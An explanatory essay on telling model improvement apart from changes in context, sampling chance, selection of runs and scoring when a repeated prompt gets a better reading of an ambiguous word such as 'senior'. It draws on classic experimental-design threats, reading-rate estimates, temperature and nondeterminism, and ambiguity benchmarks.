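# Better model or changed context? Explaining improved readings of ambiguous terms in repeated prompting experiments

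## What can change between two runs of the same prompt

A prompt, the text a user submits to a large language model, often contains a word with more than one ordinary meaning. If a user submits the same prompt twice, some months apart, only the later answer may interpret the word as they meant it. The model may have improved, but several other things can produce the same pair of answers. Telling these causes apart is a problem of experimental design that long predates language models.

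Suppose a manager asks a chatbot, "Which senior employees performed best last year?", and attaches the staff records. By "senior" she means the people who have worked there longest. In June she asks an older model, in a session with no earlier conversation. It interprets "senior" as job rank and picks the best performers from among the department heads. In October she gives a newer model the identical question and records. By then she has used her account to discuss long-service awards, and the model receives some of that discussion along with the question. This time the answer ranks the people with the most years of service.

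A more capable model could explain the improvement, but these two runs cannot show whether it did, because nobody tried the older model with the talk of long-service awards or the newer one without it. Under those conditions, the older model might have got the question right too, and the newer one might have got it wrong.

The ambiguity is realistic. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces its test of how models handle unclear requests with a query about seniority and performance, in which seniority could mean age, organisational role or joining date. The researchers gave ambiguous queries to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without hinting that anything was unclear. The models mostly attempted an answer straight away instead of asking what the user meant, so the user usually doesn't see the choice of meaning.

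### Why one answer is only a draw

A run is one submission of a prompt to a model and the answer that comes back. The context is all the text the model receives besides the prompt under test. It can include earlier turns of the conversation, stored notes about the user and web search results. It nearly always includes a system prompt, a block of hidden standing instructions that the software puts before the user's words, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026).

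The model receives the context and prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. In the example, adding "all" raises the probability that "the" comes next to 0.77.

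In the manager's case, "department heads" and "longest-serving staff" are both possible continuations at some point, either near the start of the answer or in the working that many current models write out first. The software draws one of them, and the drawn words become part of the text the model is continuing, so the rest of the answer tends to agree with them. The finished answer is worded just as confidently either way, and it doesn't show how close the two probabilities were.

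The meaning that an answer gives to an ambiguous term is its reading, and the intended reading is the one the user had in mind before the run. It would be a mistake to suppose that a model has one fixed reading of "senior" which a single run uncovers. What it has is a reading rate, the probability that a given model, in a given context, answers with the intended reading. With *m* for the model and *c* for the context:

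R(*m*, *c*) = P(the answer gives the intended reading | *m*, *c*)

The prompt and the sampling settings stay fixed across runs. Each run is either a hit or a miss, so estimating R takes many runs. For psychological tests given to models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) suggests between 5 and 100 runs, each in an independent session, depending on how much the answers vary.

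Prompting a model does not change its weights, the numbers set by training. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, only the context and the activity inside the network change. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and a developer who wants to continue a conversation has to resend the earlier messages or link the request to a stored conversation. The June exchange could therefore have affected the October run only if its text was in the October context or was used to train the newer model. In the second case, its effect would be part of the change of model.

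### Five rival explanations

Five things may have differed between the manager's two runs, and any one of them alone could explain the better answer.

| What may differ | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the older model | the newer model |
| Context | nothing from earlier exchanges | talk of long-service awards |
| Sampling | one draw | another draw |
| Selection of runs | the only answer, as far as anyone knows | perhaps the best of several |
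| Scoring | a user with no particular expectation | a user who remembers the June mistake |

The newer model may have a higher reading rate for this question even in an empty session, which is what people usually mean by "better." The provider may also have changed the system behind a model's name without announcing it, so "the same model" on two dates can be two systems. The awards discussion may instead have raised the rate, and would have done so for the older model as well. Or the rate may not have changed, and the October run happened to produce the other reading. If the manager asked three times in October and remembers the answer she liked, her selection of runs explains the improvement. Her standard may also have changed. She could count an answer that mentions both job rank and years of service as a failure in June but as a success in October, when she is looking for years of service.

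The example is hard because most of these changed at once. Between June and October, the provider released a new model, the account filled up with conversations, and the manager learned what a wrong answer to her question looks like. None of these events caused the others, but they happened over the same months. Two possible causes are confounded when they change together in the data, so that no comparison within the data can show how much of the difference each one caused. The manager has seen only two of the four combinations of model and context: the old model with an empty context, and the new model with the awards talk.

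Some made-up rates show how little can be concluded from a miss in June and a hit in October. Suppose the older model has a reading rate of 20% and the newer one 80%, whatever the context. The chance of that pair of answers is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Now suppose the models are equally good, and each has a rate of 20% in an empty session and 80% after talk of long-service awards. The chance is again 64%, so the two runs give no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. If neither the model nor the context mattered, and the rate was always 50%, the pair would still turn up 25% of the time. The pair is therefore about two and a half times as likely if one of them matters as it is if neither does, which is weak evidence that anything changed.

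### How far the classic threats carry over

Educational researchers met the same structure in classrooms. Campbell and Stanley (1966), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a survey that first appeared in a 1963 handbook, set out what became the standard list of threats to internal validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made the difference in this particular experiment. One of their designs measures a group, applies a treatment X, and measures the group again:

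O₁  X  O₂

Campbell and Stanley introduce this design as a "bad example" because many things besides X, which they call rival hypotheses, can explain the difference between O₁ and O₂. The manager's two runs follow this design, and what counts as X depends on her question. If she wants to know whether the newer model is better, X is the change of model and the awards discussion is a rival hypothesis. If she wants to know whether earlier conversations help, X is the awards discussion and the change of model is a rival hypothesis.

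*History* is their name for events, other than the treatment, that occur between the two measurements. Their example is a 1940 classroom study in which France fell while students were reading Nazi propaganda, and the news probably changed the students' attitudes more than the reading did. The awards discussion is history in this sense. The experimenter could not keep the news from the students, but an event can reach a model with fixed weights only as text in its context, so a tester who can empty the context can rule out history.

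*Maturation* fits badly because it covers changes that come from the passage of time itself, as when pupils grow older, hungrier or more bored, and a model with fixed weights doesn't change this way. Between June and October, one model replaces another, as if different pupils had taken the second test. That is closer to what Campbell and Stanley call *selection*, where the people being compared would have differed anyway.

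*Testing*, the effect of having taken the test before, depends entirely on the context. People taking an intelligence test for the second time gain as much as three to five IQ points on average, even when nobody tells them which items they missed. The counterpart for a model is a second attempt in the same conversation, where the context includes the first answer and perhaps the user's complaint about it. A run that starts with an empty context has no such effect.

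*Instrumentation*, a change in the measuring device or in the people who score, is the threat that needs the least adjustment to apply to repeated prompting. Graders' standards drift, so for essays Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the first and second batches together and having someone grade them without knowing which came first. This works just as well for a model's answers.

*Statistical regression* is the closest entry on the list to the choice of which answers to compare, because *selection* there concerns people. If a school picks pupils for coaching because they did very badly on a test, they will on average do better on the next one even without coaching, because their low scores were partly bad luck. Similarly, users retry prompts because the first answer was wrong. If the reading rate for such a prompt stays at 50%, half of these second tries will look like progress.

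The list needs additions to suit language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) extends the tradition to them and describes a before-and-after study in which a model update goes unnoticed, so an apparent treatment effect may be a difference between model versions. This reverses the manager's problem, since the researcher meant to vary something in the prompt and the model changed too.

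### Settling what "better" means before the run

The manager can't work out what changed between runs if her intended reading changes too. She has to write it down before she sees an answer, because afterwards she could easily decide that she meant whatever a persuasive answer assumed. Dutta and colleagues specify intended readings formally. They define a query as ambiguous if more than one valid solution is consistent with it. For each meaning a user might have, they draw up a preference set, the smallest set of specifications that leaves exactly one solution. Their seniority query needs three specifications: how to measure performance, what counts as seniority, and where the threshold lies. The set leaves out anything the user doesn't care about, and any reasonable assumption about those details will do.

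In the manager's question, "performed best" is also ambiguous, and she hasn't said how many years make somebody senior. If the experiment is about the word "senior", she might write in her note that it means length of service, and that any sensible cut-off and measure of performance are acceptable. Answers based on sales figures and answers based on appraisal scores would then both count as hits, provided that they select people by years of service.

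The scoring rule also has to cover answers that do not choose one reading. Some will set out all three readings, and some will ask her what she means. These could reasonably be scored as hits, misses or a separate category, and the choice can reverse the verdict. When Dutta and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions on one set of general-knowledge questions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the share of conversations with no wrong assumptions, repeated questions or irrelevant questions also fell, from about 32% to 25%, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. Someone who chose between these measures after seeing the results could report either an improvement or a decline.

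Lin recommends registering in advance the model version, the settings, the prompt variants, the analysis and a rule for when to stop collecting runs, and keeping every raw answer so that others can check the scoring. For one question about senior staff, a dated note would probably be enough. In it, she should write what she means, which answers count, how many times she will ask and that she will keep every answer.

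"Better" here means closer to the intended reading. A newer model's answer may also be more polished, which is easy to mistake for a better reading. Psychologists have run into a similar problem. Elyoseph and colleagues got expert-level scores from ChatGPT on a scale of emotional awareness, but Lin objects that the scale may have measured skill at writing about emotions. A user may reasonably prefer a model that gives more detail and writes more fluently, but these are separate outcomes and need separate scores. The October answer would have been a hit if it were a bare list of names in order of joining date, and a miss if it were a well-presented table of department heads with a paragraph on each.

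## How far model capability alone changes the reading of an ambiguous term

To find out how much the newer model contributed, the manager could put her question and the staff records to both models in fresh sessions, where the context contains nothing from earlier exchanges or stored memory. If the newer model interprets "senior" as length of service more often than the older one, the difference is the model effect, the change in reading rate when the model changes and the context *c* does not:

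R(*newer model*, *c*) − R(*older model*, *c*)

A positive model effect may arise because the newer model tends to read the term as length of service, whoever is asking, rather than because it is better at working out what people want. In that case, a manager who meant job rank would find the newer model worse.

### How the same prompt can get a better reading

Sometimes the prompt contains a clue that a weaker model misses. If the staff records have a column of joining dates but nothing on age or job grade, only one reading of "senior" can produce an answer, and a model that checks the columns first will find it. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early test of this skill, AmbiBench, in which each sentence has two features. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, and the model has to work out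 from labelled examples in the prompt which feature decides the label. With up to 20 examples, one of OpenAI's largest models of the time did this better than the human participants. Its performance depended on both its size and its training on human feedback. Without the feedback, the largest model did worse than a smaller one, and the smaller one did worse with feedback than without it.

A stronger model may also have learned a meaning that a weaker one hasn't. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Their paper, *What Is a Clarification?*, defines a question's world ambiguity as the number of valid answers, and its model ambiguity as the number that a particular model can supply. To measure model ambiguity, they spelled out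 one reading at a time, asked the model ten times, and counted the reading as available if at least nine answers were right. Larger models could answer more of the readings, but even the strongest fell well short of the full list. The measure doesn't separate a model that can't identify a reading from one that can but lacks the fact needed to answer.

Extra knowledge can also lower the reading rate. If a user means the 2016 film, a model that also knows the 1967 film may answer with the 1967 cast, a mistake that a model knowing only the 2016 film would never make.

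A model can also consider several readings before it settles on one. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, could do this. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. They also flagged many clear questions, so part of that score reflects a general tendency to say "ambiguous". When simply asked to answer the questions, the models did so more than 95% of the time in most conditions. The Claude models requested clarification most often, but they asked for it in at most about 5% of cases. A later model could therefore improve by using an ability its predecessor already had.

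When nothing in the prompt settles the meaning, the model defaults to the reading its training has made most probable. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied defaults in a related problem, where a developer leaves a requirement out of a prompt. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and stated only half of a task's requirements in each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. For o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, the figure was 44.7%, about a fifth higher than for Llama 3.3 70B.

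These defaults can get worse when the model changes. Across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, most behaviour stayed stable or improved, but the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt omitted, almost twice the share for requirements that it stated. One GPT-4o update in 2024 made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Only a developer who wanted skimmable text would see this as a loss of ability.

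### When a default happens to match

Suppose three managers send the identical question and records, and one means age, one job rank and one length of service. The model receives the same text each time, so it has no way to tell them apart. If each answer adopts a single reading, the three reading rates cannot add up to more than one:

R(age) + R(rank) + R(service) ≤ 1

The average over the three managers is then at most one third, however capable the model is. If the older model already gives one of the three readings every time, a newer model can only raise the rate for one manager by lowering it for another. The newer model could still serve the public better by favouring the reading most people intend, but if most people who write "senior" mean job rank, that improvement would make the answer worse for the manager in the example.

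The limit doesn't apply to an answer that covers several readings. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible interpretations with an answer for each, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. All three managers would find their own reading in such a list. The scoring rule that the manager wrote down beforehand determines whether the list counts as a hit.

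To test whether a model uses the context or just happens to default to the right reading, she can change the clue. If one set of records contains only joining dates and another only job grades, a competent model should switch readings, while a model that merely favours length of service will try to apply it to both. She can also give the older model a prompt that specifies "senior by length of service". If it then ranks people correctly, it could already do the task, and only its default reading differed from the one she meant.

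Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of the second kind in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, using AmbigQA, a set of real Google search questions whose possible meanings annotators have listed. They picked one meaning of each question at random as the user's, then tested models with the original wording and with wording that spelled out that meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 59.1% to 68.7%, so it had some facts that it had not used because it read the question differently. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Its main problem was probably missing knowledge, although some models seem to keep to one reading even when the question rules it out.

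The same experiment suggests that knowledge explains most of the gap between models on the original questions. For four models whose scores ranged from 33% to 59%, Baan and colleagues also report how often the answer was right under any valid reading. Each model's score for the randomly chosen reading was 76% to 78% of its score for any valid reading. The better models gave more valid answers, but those answers were hardly more likely to be the ones the user wanted. This fits the limit above, because a model has no clue to which meaning is intended when the meaning is chosen at random.

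Greater capability may also make a model's default reading more stable without making it more suitable. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences that fitted more than one rule. In separate sessions, they asked for the next number and for the rule. The two answers agreed 67% of the time for the oldest of three models and 82% for GPT-4, the most capable. This does not show that GPT-4 chose the rule a particular user had in mind. A model with a very stable default will give some users the reading they intended nearly every time and others almost never.

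### Measuring models against a user with a fixed meaning

The most direct recent comparison comes from Dutta and colleagues, who built a simulated user that has one set of preferences and can reveal nothing else. If the model offers a solution, the simulator replies with any preferences it violates. If the model asks a question relevant to a preference, the simulator reveals that preference. Otherwise, it tells the model to use its best judgement. Conversations last up to ten turns. They restricted the simulator because a language model that plays a user freely sometimes gives away the solution. With GPT-5 as the user, the unrestricted version disclosed too much in about 3% of conversations, compared with 1.7% for the restricted one.

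The researchers took queries from three benchmarks: 1,142 general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA, 1,141 requests for information from a database from Ambrosia, and 747 requests for charts from nvBench 2.0. The model has to turn the Ambrosia requests into SQL, a query language. Each query appears once for every annotated reading, with a simulated user who wants that reading. This makes 3,649 conversations for AmbigQA, 2,689 for Ambrosia and 2,251 for nvBench 2.0.

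Their main summary figure is the clean interaction rate (CIR), the percentage of conversations in which the model makes no wrong assumption and asks no repeated or irrelevant questions. A conversation is not clean if the model lists the department heads and then corrects itself when the simulated user says that "senior" means length of service, however good its second answer is.

| CIR (%) | AmbigQA | Ambrosia | nvBench 2.0 |
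|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 34.8 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 23.4 | 36.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.5 | 37.6 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 19.9 |
| Expected maximum without asking | 31.3 | 42.4 | 33.2 |

The last row, which is not from Dutta and colleagues, is the number of queries divided by the number of conversations. Assuming each answer fits one reading, a model that never asks a question can match only one of the users who send a given query, so this is the highest average we can expect from it.

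On AmbigQA, the two stronger models are roughly at this maximum and Phi-4 reaches about two thirds of it. Dutta and colleagues suggest that a model with a higher CIR is better able to infer the intended interpretation on the first turn. But users with different intentions sent the same words, so a model that doesn't ask can't tell which interpretation a user intended. A likelier explanation of the ten-point gap is that the stronger models more often gave an answer that fitted at least one listed reading.

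The four models' scores on Ambrosia span only 2.8 points, and GPT-5.4 comes third. Dutta and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times with an improved system prompt, and its CIR had a standard deviation of 2.76 points, averaged over the three benchmarks. If the other models vary as much, two equally good models would often differ by three or four points, so the Ambrosia results give no real evidence that any of the four is better. The gap on AmbigQA is too large to attribute to this variation.

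CIR can differ from the rate at which a model correctly guesses the user's reading. A model can have a clean conversation without guessing if it asks one relevant question and then answers, and it can guess correctly but spoil the conversation by adding an irrelevant question. CIR also doesn't show whether the model had the facts or could write the query, so Dutta and colleagues report accuracy separately. Accuracy at the end of the AmbigQA conversations was 34% for Phi-4 and 63% for GPT-5.4, a much larger gap than the one in CIR. The models seldom asked anything in this experiment, so CIR is close to the share of users whose reading the first answer matched.

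The improved system prompt included a statement that the queries were ambiguous and an instruction not to silently assume the most familiar meaning. It raised GPT-5.4's CIR to 39.5% on AmbigQA, 44.8% on Ambrosia and 32.0% on nvBench 2.0. The first two figures exceed the maximum for a model that never asks. On Ambrosia and nvBench 2.0, this prompt made more difference than any change of model in the table.

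### Knowing when to ask

Asking is the main way past that limit, so a newer model might improve because it is better at recognising when to ask. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models asked or answered at the right moment in 6,120 short conversations with simulated users, some of whom were vague, contradictory or unwilling to explain. A model could do well on this benchmark and still choose the wrong meaning whenever it had to guess.

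Over whole conversations, larger models did better. Qwen 2.5 scored 57.9% with 7 billion parameters and 74.7% with 72 billion. Llama 3.1 scored 71.2% with 8 billion and 77.1% with 70 billion. Reasoning models did not consistently do better than the others. OpenAI's o3 scored 64.2%, compared with 72.1% for GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.6%, compared with 72.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

The results for the opening turn alone are different, and closer to the manager's situation. The larger Llama was still far ahead, at 83.1% against 53.4%, but the smaller Qwen beat the larger one by 87.4% to 78.9%. DeepSeek-R1 now beat DeepSeek-V3, by 84.6% to 64.7%. On words with more than one meaning, the category nearest to "senior", both reasoning models beat their counterparts, with o3 at 90.6% and GPT-4.1 at 78.8%. On requests of unclear scope, o3 scored only 28.2%, against 63.5% for GPT-4.1. Each category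 has just 85 opening queries, so the exact figures call for some caution, but they don't support a general claim that bigger or more deliberate models handle ambiguity better.

These models were also given the explicit task of choosing between asking and answering. That probably explains why they asked much more often than the models Su and Cardie tested. It also makes the scores a poor predictor of what a chatbot will do when someone simply types a question.

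### What a newer model may have learned in the meantime

Suppose that after June the manager posted her exchange online, complaining that the chatbot had confused seniority with rank. If the provider trained the October model on that post, the model could have learned the intended reading from it, and clearing the context would not remove what it had learned. The improvement would count as a model effect, but it might be limited to her question and not extend to other ambiguous words.

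A newer model is more likely to have learned a reading less directly. Between two training runs, a technical term may become common, a new film may give an old title a second meaning, or a company may publish its own definition of "senior". Baan and colleagues cite earlier work by Sedova and colleagues, which found that models tend to prefer the readings of a name that are more frequent in training data. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if later text could shift a model's default reading.

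Tamkin and colleagues found evidence that further training can change how a model handles ambiguity. They trained a GPT-3 model on 272 ambiguous examples from four of their six tasks, and its accuracy rose sharply on the two tasks it had not seen. Training on a control set of unambiguous examples did not have this effect. The model learned a general skill from artificial sentences chosen to teach it. The experiment doesn't show whether a current model would pick up the meaning of one term from one web page.

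Published benchmarks have the same problem. AmbigQA's development questions, readings and answers have been public since 2020, so recent models may have been trained on them. That could explain some of the stronger models' lead on AmbigQA, but ordinary factual knowledge could explain it equally well, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two.

The manager can check whether the newer model's training data ends before her post appeared. If it does, the post cannot explain the improvement. It would be more useful to write a set of similar unpublished questions, each with a different ambiguous word and clues that settle its meaning, and give them to both models. If the newer model is better only on the question about senior staff, it has probably learned something about that question or has a different default for that word. If it is better across the set, a memory of her post cannot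 be the reason.

### How large an improvement to expect

For ambiguous questions without clues, the best available estimate of the average gain across users from a more capable model is between zero and about ten percentage points. The upper figure is the AmbigQA gap between Phi-4 and GPT-5.4, which probably differ more in capability than one provider's successive models. This average counts every reading equally. If the model's default reading changes, the rate for a particular user's reading can rise or fall by much more.

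A more capable model should help more where the weaker model lacks knowledge. Questions about people, films and events often have meanings that a small model has never learned, and on AmbigQA's original questions Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 points higher than Qwen3-8B. Much of that lead comes from recalling the answers, so the difference in reading is smaller. Newer models also don't always have more factual knowledge. On the same test, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 24.7%, while its predecessor OLMo 2 scored 33.9% at the same size. Baan and colleagues think this may reflect the newer model's emphasis on reasoning and following instructions over factual knowledge.

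Widely shared conventions are also easier for a model to guess than exceptions. Yang and colleagues found that models met 70.7% of format requirements that the prompt omitted, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of omitted requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. If a company has its own convention, such as counting only people above a certain pay grade as "senior", a more capable model will not discover it unless the records or its training data contain the definition.

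"Senior" is an ordinary word, so any recent model has presumably learned all three of its meanings. If the staff records list age, grade and joining date, better knowledge of the word should add little, and a large model effect would most likely mean that the newer model defaults to a different meaning. If the records list only joining dates, and the June model overlooked this but the October model noticed it, their results could differ by most of the range from zero to 100%, and the improvement would be due to the newer model.

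## Chance differences between runs

The manager has only one answer from each model, so the improvement she saw may be due entirely to sampling variance, the variation between answers when the model, prompt and context stay the same.

### How temperature turns scores into a draw

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

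P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, which the provider or developer sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one.

Suppose the older model is partway through its answer and is about to name the group it will rank. "Department" has a logit of 2.00, "longest" has 1.15, and the other tokens have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, "department" has a probability of 0.70 and "longest" has 0.30. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects "department" if the number is below 0.70 and "longest" otherwise.

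A lower temperature widens the gap between the probabilities, and a higher one narrows it. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, and at 2 they are 0.60 and 0.40. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

The rest of the answer tends to agree with the word drawn here. Suppose an answer that opens with "longest" keeps to length of service 98% of the time, while one that opens with "department" switches to length of service 2% of the time. The reading rate is then:

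0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.308

The answer may contain several hundred sampled tokens, but the first one almost entirely determines which reading of the term the answer uses. A reasoning model has more opportunity to reconsider before it answers, which would make the 98% and 2% less extreme.

Temperature also changes the reading rate. At a temperature of 0.5, the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.17, and at zero the manager would probably get the department heads every time. If she lowered the temperature to remove chance from her comparison, the model could become consistently wrong.

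### A miss followed by a hit

Let *p* be a reading rate that stays the same between two fresh sessions. The probability of a miss followed by a hit is then:

(1 − *p*) × *p*

At *p* = 0.3 this is 0.21. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9.

If 1,000 users each asked such a question twice, with a 0.3 chance of a hit each time, we'd expect about 490 to get two misses and 90 to get two hits. Another 210 would get a miss and then a hit, and 210 a hit and then a miss. Some users would conclude that the model had improved, and about as many that it had got worse, even though nothing had changed between the two runs.

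Once the manager knows that the June answer was a miss, the chance that the next one is a hit is *p*, here 0.3. The chance of a hit is higher if she runs the prompt several times and keeps the best answer.

A chance improvement is unlikely only when the older model's hit rate was close to zero. In an extreme case given by Wang (2025) in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. If the older model had given no hits in 50 runs, its rate would probably be below about 6%, and one hit from the newer model would be fairly good evidence of a change, but the manager has no such record for June.

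### How many runs it takes

To compare two reading rates, she needs enough runs in each condition for a real difference to stand out from chance. The usual formula for the number per condition is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which will find a difference in 5% of experiments where none exists. The test is two-sided because the newer model could be worse. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that if the true difference is the assumed size, the test will detect it in 80% of experiments.

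For rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so she needs 93 runs per condition, or 186 altogether. The number rises quickly as the gap shrinks:

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | about 10 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 93 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 388 |
| 0.5 and 0.55 | 1,565 |

The formula is only a rough guide for samples as small as ten. Detecting a gap of ten points, about the difference between Phi-4 and GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA, would take nearly 400 runs of each model on a single prompt.

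Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs for psychological tests, but experiments at the two ends of that range differ greatly in statistical power. With 20 runs per condition, the power to distinguish a rate of 0.5 from one of 0.7 is only about 25%. The observed gap would have to reach about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true gap of 20 points.

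### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so a model with fixed weights should always give the same answer to the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). He gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

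All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so this split changed only the wording. The same kind of split between "department" and "longest" would change the reading.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1234 to 1230, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238, which rounds to 1240. A model's logits come from very long sums, so adding the numbers in a different order can change the logits slightly.

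On a shared server, the order of the additions depends on how many requests are processed together. The server combines requests from several users into a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the hardware busy. If the manager asks her question at a quiet time and again at a busy time, the rounding may differ, even though the model does not use other users' text to answer her.

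A different explanation, given by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, is that the processor's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He objects that the standard computations for generating text don't depend on which thread finishes first. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, the results were identical to the last bit, but they changed when he changed the batch size.

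Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of batch size, processor type and number of processors. With 16-bit numbers, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. The variation disappeared with more precise 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is large partly because the competition has few problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points.

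They also recorded the probabilities at a point where two answers split. In one answer, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding can easily reverse such a small difference. It is much less likely to reverse 0.70 against 0.30 directly, but an earlier change in wording could change the probabilities themselves.

A fixed seed doesn't solve this problem. The seed is the starting value for the software's random numbers, so the same seed should produce the same sequence of draws. At temperature zero there are no random draws, so the seed has no effect. At higher temperatures, a slight change in the probabilities can still change which token is selected if the random number is close to the boundary between two tokens. Wang adds that fixing the seed only works on exactly the same model, so the manager can't use it to make chance affect the older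 and newer models equally.

People who run their own models can remove this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant computations with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased generation time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the same approach. Chatbot users can't make this change because the provider controls the arithmetic. Even with the variation removed, 93 identical answers count as only one observation.

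### How often repeated answers change from wrong to right

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, measured how much variation remains at temperature zero. They gave 60 mathematics questions to two small models, Phi-4 Mini Reasoning and Qwen 2.5 7B, using two prompt wordings and two limits on answer length. They then repeated the full set of runs twice with the same seed, model files and software version, producing 960 new outputs to compare with the originals.

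Only 230 of the new outputs matched the original text exactly, all from Qwen and none from Phi's 480. Length partly explains the difference between the models, because Qwen's answers to one of the two prompts were typically only four or five tokens long, while Phi usually wrote hundreds or thousands. Zhang and Zhang could not identify the source of the variation.

Despite changes in their wording, 882 of the 960 outputs (92%) were scored the same as before. Zhang and Zhang's totals imply that, of the other 78, 37 went from wrong to right and 41 from right to wrong. We'd expect this near balance from chance. Someone who saw only the 37 improvements would see apparent progress, even though neither the model nor the prompt had changed.

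These results come from maths answers, and the rate for an ambiguous word could be higher or lower. But they show that text and outcome have to be compared separately. Two answers to the manager's question could have almost no sentences in common and still both rank people by years of service.

### Luck in the answers and luck in the questions

Suppose the manager follows the earlier suggestion and tests both models on a set of similar questions, each with a different ambiguous word. Chance now enters in two ways. Wang uses the term prediction noise for variation between a model's answers to one question, and data noise for variation that comes from testing on one set of questions when another would have done equally well. Their variances add up:

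total variance = data variance + prediction variance

When answers are scored as hits or misses, the prediction variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the questions, where *p* is a question's reading rate, and the data variance is the variance of *p* between questions. If *p* is 0.3 for half the questions and 0.7 for the other half, the prediction variance is 0.21, the data variance is 0.04 and the total is 0.25.

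Suppose the temperature is zero and these rates become exactly 0 and 1. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises to 0.25, so the total is the same. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. A low temperature can therefore make a result look more reliable without making it a better guide to how the model would do on other questions.

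More runs per question reduce prediction noise, but only more questions can reduce data noise for a single model. In a comparison of two models, however, much of the data noise can cancel out. If both models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes less. For models A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is large when the same questions are easy or hard for both models. Suppose the older model has rates of 0.3 and 0.7 on two questions and the newer one has 0.4 and 0.8. Each model's rate differs by 0.4 between the questions, but the difference between the models is 0.1 on both. Pairing does not cancel prediction noise, because the random variation in one model's answer is independent of that in the other's.

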